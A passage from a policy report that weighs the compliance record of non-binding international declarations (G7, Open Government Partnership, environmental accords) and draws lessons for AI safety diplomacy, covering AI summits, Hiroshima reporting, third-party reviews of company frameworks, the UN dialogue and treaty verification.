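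More recent G7 results show how compliance differed between easy and hard promises from the same summit. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assessed 20 of the 148 promises that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. Average compliance was 80%. The six promises on AI, quantum technology and other digital subjects averaged 91%, according to the G7 Research Group. These six mostly concerned investment, skills and the adoption of new technology, which governments had economic reasons to support.

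The lowest score, 31%, went to a promise to write a joint roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with criteria that would set a "minimum threshold" for the market. No member complied fully, and France, Germany and Japan failed outright. The task closely resembles setting the shared AI risk thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul, because in both cases governments had to agree on a common standard that could later restrict trade or industry.

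Over a longer period, G7 and G20 members have carried out digital promises about as well as promises overall. *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 summit in Évian, gives an average of 74% for 22 G7 promises on digital subjects, compared with 78% overall. For the G20, Kirton reports 75% for digital subjects and 71% overall. Differences this small could easily result from the researchers' choice of promises to assess.

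### Independent reporting in the Open Government Partnership

The Open Government Partnership (OGP), which eight governments founded in 2011, has had regular independent evaluation since soon after it began. Most digital declarations lack this. To take part, a government endorses a declaration, writes an action plan with civil society groups that usually covers two years, and agrees in advance to independent reports on its progress. By 2021 the OGP had 78 member countries.

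*OGP Vital Signs* (Falla 2021) reviewed nearly 200 national plans from 2012 to 2020. Governments substantially or fully carried out about two thirds of their commitments within the plan period. About one in five commitments led to a significant change in how government worked within that period, a figure that excludes changes that took longer.

Neither rate improved over the decade. The share of commitments that reviewers considered ambitious fell from 55% to just over 40%, although the fall was not statistically significant. Independent reports therefore did not produce a steady rise in performance, but may have prevented a decline. Members carried out about half of the reviewers' main recommendations, which suggests that governments read the reports and act on them.

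Several features went with better results in Falla's analysis:

- Ambition was the strongest predictor of changes in government practice. A plan made up entirely of ambitious commitments had 33% more strong early results than a plan with none.
- Governments achieved more when the same office was in charge throughout the plan. A change of government made no clear difference.
- Plans that officials regularly discussed with civil society had higher completion rates and led to more changes.

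Falla works for the OGP and makes no claim about causes. A government that already believes in openness will probably write ambitious plans, keep its staff in place and talk to campaigners. OGP members improved more than other countries on several measures of openness, whether or not they had made a commitment on the subject. This suggests that much of the difference comes from the kind of government that joins.

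There is some evidence that a well-staffed secretariat helps governments involve the public in writing their plans. According to the Open Government Partnership's *Vital Signs Full Report* (2021), recent members do this more than earlier members did when they joined. Practice improved with the calendar year rather than with a country's own experience, which suggests a cause shared across the partnership. Possible causes are clearer standards and a larger support staff, which since 2018 has had someone responsible for each country. This evidence does not show that governments carried out more of their plans.

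The effect on precision is easier to see. Governments seem to write commitments more carefully when they know that someone will check them. In December 2021 the United States invited governments to announce commitments at its first Summit for Democracy, and 55 governments made 827. Most of these governments also belonged to the Open Government Partnership (OGP). The OGP (2022) found that about a fifth of the summit commitments contained no specific, measurable activity and that 15% described past achievements, while 99% of recent OGP commitments contained something that a reviewer could verify. The gap is large, although the OGP was comparing a rival format with its own.

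Some of them later submitted their summit pledges to that check. Open Government Partnership's *OGP Commitments that Include a Summit Pledge* lists 42 commitments in the action plans of 15 countries that include a summit pledge.

The OGP's reviewers also publish bad results. Repubblika, a Maltese civil society group, reports that the reviewers found only one in four commitments in Malta's plan for 2023 to 2025 substantially complete, and none with significant results. In Canada's plan for 2022 to 2024, 98 of 106 activities were complete or well advanced, according to the OGP. OGP members accept publication when they join, before they know whether the findings will embarrass them. Signatories of the Christchurch Call had never agreed to such reports, and some objected when volunteers wrote them.

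Even so, independent review does not make an easy promise more significant. In *United States' 2022-2024 Results Report*, Schuman (2025), an American open-government campaigner, responds to the reviewers' finding that the United States had met many of its objectives. He argues that most of these were tasks the government had already set itself, and that the next administration reversed what it had achieved. Independent evaluation also takes many people. The reporting body worked with 80 researchers, reviewers, copywriters and translators in a single year, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Independent Reporting Mechanism Accountability Report 2025/26*.

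### Environmental promises

Research on environmental agreements has found more benefit from review procedures. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998), edited by David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff, contains 14 case studies and concludes that regular reviews of implementation can help governments find and solve problems. It also concludes that non-binding agreements sometimes achieved more than binding ones, because governments were willing to accept clearer and more ambitious targets when these were not binding.

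In 1987, North Sea ministers declared that they would cut several kinds of pollution by about half by 1995. Most countries came close to the target for phosphorus but missed the one for nitrogen, although the two targets had the same signatories, the same deadline and similar precision. Governments could reduce much of the phosphorus through better sewage treatment and changes to detergents, while cutting nitrogen meant confronting farmers. The declaration shows that non-binding texts can be precise, but its results still depended heavily on how difficult each cut was.

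Unlike G20 scores, case studies can show how a decision moves through ministries and parliaments. But 14 cases are too few to estimate how much a review procedure adds to national action, and pollution is easier to measure than the risk from an AI model.

### Unable or unwilling?

*On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, sets out one of the two main theories of why states fail to keep international promises. Under this *managerial* theory, states usually mean to keep their word, but fail because of unclear texts, a lack of capacity or delays. Chayes and Chayes were among the optimists whom Downs and colleagues criticised.

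Downs and colleagues replied that demanding promises need penalties, an argument that became the basis of the *enforcement* theory. The theories predict different patterns of failure. If the main problem is capacity, poorer signatories should fail most often. If the main problem is incentives, rich and capable signatories should also fail when a promise is burdensome and their rivals might not keep it.

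Several failures fit the managerial theory:

- In the OGP, the gap in implementation between the richest and poorest members was more than 30%, even after Falla accounted for other differences.
- Some governments told the OECD that its AI Principles were too broad to apply and that they lacked technical knowledge or money.
- Participants in the Paris Call reported that many government bodies did not understand what the "public core" of the internet was.

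The failures with the largest consequences for AI safety fit the enforcement theory better. The governments that planned shared risk thresholds included the richest in the world. Anthropic said it gave up its commitment to pause training because competitors might carry on. Most companies with a framework scored zero on internal audit, which large firms know how to organise. Some of the world's best-staffed ministries failed on the G7's minerals roadmap.

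It is harder to tell whether vagueness caused failures to comply. Chayes and Chayes treated it as a cause, and some of it was unavoidable because nobody knew in 2024 how to measure the risk from an advanced model. But signatories wrote these texts themselves and may have kept them vague to avoid being held to anything precise. If so, clearer drafting would not have improved compliance, because fewer governments would have signed. The companies' frameworks are a partial test, since each company could make its own thresholds as clear as it liked, and few companies made them clear.

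Secrecy is a problem under both theories, particularly in cybersecurity. Other governments can neither help nor penalise a state if they do not know what it has done. The German Marshall Fund said the most important obstacle to implementing cyber norms was the lack of transparency about what states do. It also doubted that enforcing them was realistic, for both technical and political reasons.

### Did one sponsoring government make the difference?

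The features in the table may matter less than whether a government treats a declaration as its own project. New Zealand financed the Christchurch Call's secretariat, France did most of the work on the Paris Call, and Britain paid for the secretariat of the scientific report that followed Bletchley. Each of these governments also did more at home, or in related diplomacy, than most other signatories. If committed governments both create secretariats and take action, secretariats and action will occur together even if the secretariats have no effect.

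The summit data are consistent with this. Host countries had 46% better odds of compliance at the G20 and 19% better odds at the G7. Canada, which hosted the 2025 G7 summit, scored 93% and came second to the European Union in van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's ranking. Hosts probably choose subjects they already plan to act on, and they have the most to lose if their summit looks like a failure.

Relying on a sponsor also makes a declaration fragile. There is no public sign of the promised new evaluation of the Christchurch Call since New Zealand stopped paying for the secretariat, though the funding change may not be the reason. France has shifted its attention from the Paris Call's original principles to AI. The OECD Principles are the main exception, because the organisation's members jointly pay for its staff and reporting continues whoever is in office. Similarly, completion rates in the Open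 Government Partnership did not fall even though, by its own figures, the share of member countries where the president's or prime minister's office helped write the plan fell from 60% to about 40%. A stable office lower in government may be a reasonable substitute for a leader's attention once the routine exists.

Sponsorship cannot fully explain the pattern, since Japan, Canada and Australia set up safety institutes although they had not founded the AI summits. Britain also co-hosted the summit where governments endorsed both institutes and work on thresholds, so its support alone does not explain why only the institutes followed. The handover to France, which had other priorities, may have contributed, because governments had planned to bring their threshold proposals to the French summit but could build institutes without the next host. Rapson and Kirton found that G7 members complied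 more with promises from summits hosted by Britain and less with those from summits hosted by France and Canada. Their result covers promises on every subject, so it is only weak evidence that a joint project suffers when it passes to a less interested host.

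## What does the record imply for AI safety diplomacy?

At the AI summits held since Seoul, each closing declaration has had more signatories than the last, but the latest contains almost nothing about severe risks. Several proposed reforms would make it easier to see whether signatories keep their promises, but few would make a government or company keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage to its rivals.

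### From Paris to Geneva

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Business Standard (2025) reports that 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the closing statement, and that the United States and Britain refused. The signatories wanted a more diverse AI industry, an ethical approach based on human rights, and help for developing countries to build their own capacity. Britain stayed out partly because it thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. It also complained that the text did not deal with the harder questions about national security.

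The United States did endorse the next declaration, in New Delhi in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsers, including Britain, China and Russia, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration has seven themes, such as skills, science and energy efficiency. Under each, the endorsers recognised or took note of something voluntary, such as a charter, a playbook or a shared collection of tools. A government that takes note of a charter acknowledges that it exists but promises nothing. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text, and the word "safety" does not appear. The declaration sets no deadlines and names no officials.

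Leaders changed very little of the declaration at the summit. The draft that EU delegations received nine days earlier, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is nearly identical to the final version. AI companies made separate promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

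There is little visible follow-up. The OECD plans to contribute to the Trusted AI Commons, the shared collection of tools. Nobody appears to have published an account of what individual governments did about either the Paris or the New Delhi text.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, lists the summit's two priorities as using AI for prosperity and encouraging "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", so safety is at least back on the agenda. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is leading preparations, which include public consultations. The government expects to spend nearly six million francs, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, Swissinfo (2026) reports.

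### More signatures, looser promises

| Text | Signatories | United States | China | Example of what governments undertook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Support a research network on the safety of advanced AI |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk by February 2025 |
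| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | Yes | Support capacity-building in developing countries |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Yes | Yes | Take note of voluntary guides and platforms |

The most precise of these texts had the fewest signatories, and China was not among them. The one with the most signatories is so vague that a government could hardly break it. Four texts are not enough to show that having more signatories causes vagueness, because the hosts also chose different subjects for them. The Bletchley Declaration was vaguer than the Seoul Ministerial Statement, though it had about as many signatories.

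A declaration signed by many countries can be worthwhile for access to AI or for training people, since every country has a stake in those. It is less useful for severe risks, because most of the 90 governments that signed in New Delhi have no leading developer to supervise. Their agreement is weak evidence that the United States and China can agree on safety, as neither had to accept anything about safety to sign. Bletchley is better evidence, since both signed a text that mentioned catastrophic harm.

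### A permanent staff and rules for hosts

Summit agendas have depended heavily on the host. In a memo written around the time of the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed ways to reduce that dependence. A core group of leading AI countries would choose each host by vote two years ahead, rotating between regions where possible. The previous, current and next hosts would work together as a "troika" on a multi-year plan. A small permanent staff would serve every host, and ministers and experts would meet between summits to check progress on earlier promises.

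They also recommended splitting each summit into two tracks, one for the core countries and leading AI companies to discuss advanced AI, and one for a much wider group to discuss the public benefits of AI. A host could then invite 90 governments without having to find wording on dangerous models that all 90 could accept.

The best argument for a permanent staff is that nobody was responsible for continuing the work on risk thresholds between the Seoul and Paris summits. Several governments would need to fund the staff, so that it would not depend on a single sponsor the way the Christchurch Call's secretariat did.

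Still, the plan would probably not have saved the thresholds. Velasco and colleagues would leave each host with the final say over its summit's results, so a permanent staff could have reminded ministers of the earlier promise, but France could still have dropped it. They also say the summits benefited early on from having no formal structure, because governments could meet quickly and adapt to new developments.

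Some of the plan has come about informally. By February 2026 governments knew the hosts for 2027 and 2028, and the Swiss president said he looked forward to working with the Emirates. India, Switzerland and the Emirates could act as a troika now, but there is no sign of a shared agenda or a permanent staff.

### Dates and named officials

Deadlines and named officials would be easy to add to the next declaration. Outsiders would then know when to check on a promise and whom to ask, as they did with the Seoul deadline and the OECD's contact points.

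The threshold promise also had a date, and G20 promises with dates did worse than those without, which counts against relying on dates. Dates therefore seem most useful for tasks that each signatory can finish alone and has no strong reason to avoid.

Sharing information about AI incidents may be a suitable subject. It was among the topics of the G7's AI talks in 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments could promise to name, by a set date, an official who receives and passes on warnings. Like the Christchurch Call's crisis protocols, this would mostly require coordination, since each participant benefits from the others' warnings. It would be harder to get governments and companies to report incidents that embarrass them.

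### Public reporting: the Hiroshima test

The G7 has already tried regular public reporting by AI companies. Its Hiroshima AI Process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the OECD launched a framework for companies to report how they apply the code. The original version had 39 questions on subjects such as risk assessment, security and governance.

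The OECD publishes every report in full and does not review or verify any of them. Its list shows how participation has changed:

| Reports published | 2025 | January to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 25 | 35 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| China | 0 | 0 |

Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which is a respectable rate for a voluntary exercise. Reports from France can account for all the growth in the total. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and had no reports the year before. This fits the pattern at G7 and G20 summits, where hosts tend to comply more than other members.

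Many of the participants in the Hiroshima process's reporting framework have little to do with severe risk. A Korean preparatory school has reported twice, while Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, which all signed the Seoul commitments, have not reported. Chinese companies are not eligible, because participants must come from a country that belongs to the OECD or its AI partnership, or that adheres to the OECD AI Principles. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says that 57 countries support the process through a "Friends Group". Organisations from only 11 countries have reported.

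In May 2026 the OECD released a simpler second version, with different questions for developers and for companies that use others' models. OECD (2026) named about 55 organisations that had pledged to complete it, and encouraged them to report by 1 September if they wanted to be in its next review. By the end of November about 20 of them had a new report on the list. Mistral, which never published the framework it promised in Seoul, had also pledged a Hiroshima report but had not submitted one. Amazon had reported in 2025 but not yet in 2026. The others may still report, since September was not a strict deadline, but answering a questionnaire is one of the easiest pledges for a company to keep.

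The content of the reports has been a bigger problem than the number submitted. Bogen and colleagues studied the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Some covered a whole company and others partly covered specific models, so readers could not easily compare them. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they were doing from what they planned to do, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. Some leading developers mainly linked to policies they had already published.

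Companies found the exercise useful internally because it made them clarify who was responsible for what and look for gaps. Bogen and colleagues recommend minimum standards for answers, more numbers and better tools for comparison. Companies may resist this, as some participants in the first round told University of Tokyo researchers that they objected to scoring or ranking the reports.

Climate reporting is the most encouraging precedent. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies first reported emissions inconsistently, then followed a common framework, and finally had to report by law. It cites a study that found British listed companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once reporting became mandatory. However, that cut followed a legal duty rather than a voluntary commitment, and emissions can be measured in tonnes, whereas there is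 no agreed unit for the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon.

Their own survey of large listed companies shows how selective voluntary disclosure can be. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% publicly acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because their shares were not publicly traded. Company safety frameworks have a similar gap. Stelling and colleagues found that only three of the twelve included a commitment to keep publishing risk assessments.

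### Outside reviews of company frameworks

A company's report on itself can't establish whether it follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies bring in an outside reviewer to check. By then, Anthropic and G42 had already committed to such reviews. A compliance review covers only whether the company does what its framework requires, not whether the framework is strict enough.

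The reviewer might be an accounting firm working with an organisation that tests AI models. In a thorough review, it would turn the framework into a list of specific controls, then look for evidence of each one in internal reports, staff interviews and technical systems. The company would publish a summary, delay some actions until it complied in the most important areas, and repeat the review every year. In the lightest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, the reviewer would look only at documents such as public statements and organisation charts. The company would then announce that a review had taken place, without delaying any actions.

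Banks, airlines and nuclear operators already have outside reviews. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that they may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. OpenAI and Meta partly define acceptable risk by what other companies have released, so reviews showing that rivals are following their own frameworks might also ease the pressure on both companies to loosen theirs.

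Security is the most serious practical objection to third-party reviews, because a reviewer may see how a company protects its models. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Homewood and colleagues suggest vetting reviewers, limiting their access and logging which files they open, as other sensitive industries do. Reviews also take up staff time, and a mistaken result could create false confidence.

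The vagueness of current frameworks is a harder problem. A reviewer can hardly find a breach of an undefined limit, so the company may get a clean result it doesn't deserve. Writing out the controls would at least expose the vague parts. A company that controls what the reviewer may release can also hide a bad result. For a review to count as an independent evaluation, the company has to agree to publication before it knows the findings, as governments do in the Open Government Partnership.

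### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations now has an independent scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments committed to the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the General Assembly then established it by resolution, according to the United Nations (2026). El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue's first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel presented its annual report there in an hour-long morning slot, according to the programme reproduced in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

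All 193 UN members could take part in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers attended. The main themes of the co-chairs' summary were unequal access to AI, technical capacity, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. It describes the discussion and possible areas of agreement, so it contains no commitments for governments to carry out.

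The Dialogue's advantage is that no host can leave a country out. It will also meet regularly, regardless of which governments are interested in AI that year, and the panel may reach governments that take no part in the International AI Safety Report. But the two scientific assessments may duplicate each other, and a forum for every country is slow to agree on limits for a few companies. UN members approved norms on cybersecurity in 2015 and took another ten years to agree on a permanent forum for discussing them.

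Membership does not remove political differences either, and Brookings describes the US-China divide as widening over the summer of 2026. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states still control the agenda, negotiation and implementation of non-binding commitments on AI, even when many companies and campaigners attend. If so, the UN can host talks between the US and China, but the two governments would still have to reach agreement themselves.

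### How AI differs from the earlier cases

The earlier declarations are an imperfect guide to AI safety. One encouraging difference is that advanced AI has very few developers to supervise. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that international rules for the most advanced AI could focus on five to ten companies. By contrast, terrorist footage can spread through any small video site, as it did after the Buffalo attack, and almost any state can mount a cyberattack. An agreement on advanced AI might therefore work with only a few signatories, if they were the right ones.

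The other differences make agreement harder. AI also changes faster than diplomats usually work. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, task length would grow almost fivefold in the 16 months between the New Delhi and Geneva summits. A threshold that governments agree on at one summit could be out of date by the next. They would therefore need a quick way to revise it.

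Advanced AI also has military value, so governments have a reason to want the capabilities they are supposed to limit. Supporters of the Paris Call had a similar conflict over espionage and offensive cyber operations. By contrast, no signatory of the Christchurch Call wanted terrorist footage to spread.

Rivalry between the United States and China makes a promise to hold back a powerful model harder to keep, because each government may fear losing a strategic lead if its developers do so. None of the earlier declarations succeeded with a promise that demanding, so their record is not evidence that the same methods would work for this one.

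### What companies may agree among themselves

There are few developers, but American competition law is an obstacle to their agreeing on a slowdown directly, because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

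The claim may fail, because supporting a slowdown is different from agreeing to one. But the risk of such a suit could discourage companies from discussing a joint pause at all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the competition experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

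The Seoul commitments probably carry less legal risk than a joint limit agreed among companies, because each company writes its own framework and decides for itself when to stop. For the same reason, the commitments give no company any assurance about what its rivals will do. A joint limit would be legally safer if governments imposed it.

### Treaties and verification

Supporters of binding rules often model their proposals on nuclear controls. Belfield describes how such a system could grow in stages. Governments would first require developers to give notice of their largest training runs, and might later require approval. An international agency, like the one that inspects nuclear sites, would set common standards and check that national regulators applied them. Countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced AI chips, which would give them a strong reason to join.

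The chips would also make verification possible. Each could have a unique number in a registry, and inspectors could check at random that it was where its owner said. Another proposal is to send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the inspector learns nothing about the content of its work. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

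He acknowledges that this depends on advanced AI continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power in one place. If developers find much more efficient methods, or can spread training over many small sites, inspectors could miss the training. He also expects the system to take years or decades to build.

Critics can reply that such an agreement is politically out of reach. Some of the conditions Belfield relied on in September 2024 no longer hold. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the American reporting rules. Belfield expected governments to develop the safeguards at the AI summits, but the summits moved on to other subjects. The United States declined to sign even the non-binding Paris statement, and a treaty would need the approval of two thirds of the Senate. The Council of Europe's convention shows that a binding text on AI is possible, but it covers human rights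 and democracy, not limits on dangerous models.

The other objection is that a treaty would leave out the countries that matter most. Belfield's chip agreement would build on existing export controls, which the United States uses against China. He also proposes a joint AI project between the United States and its allies, with agreements with adversaries coming last. If China stayed out, American companies would have the same reason to keep developing AI that Anthropic gave for dropping its commitment to pause.

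An agreement can survive without some important countries. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and China joined only in 1992. But the United States and the Soviet Union, the two leading nuclear powers, belonged from the start. The equivalent for AI would be an agreement that included both the United States and China, even if few others signed.

Each side's ability to check on the other might matter more than whether that agreement was legally binding. North Sea governments set precise pollution targets in a non-binding declaration, and the results could be measured. A working method of verification would also test whether OpenAI and Anthropic meant their offers to join a verifiable slowdown, which commit the companies to little while nobody can verify one. Military data centres would remain a serious gap, because neither government is likely to admit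 foreign inspectors.

Governments can start on the technical work without a treaty. The national institutes have already compared their testing methods on public models, and they could try out ways of verifying chip use with companies that volunteer a data centre.
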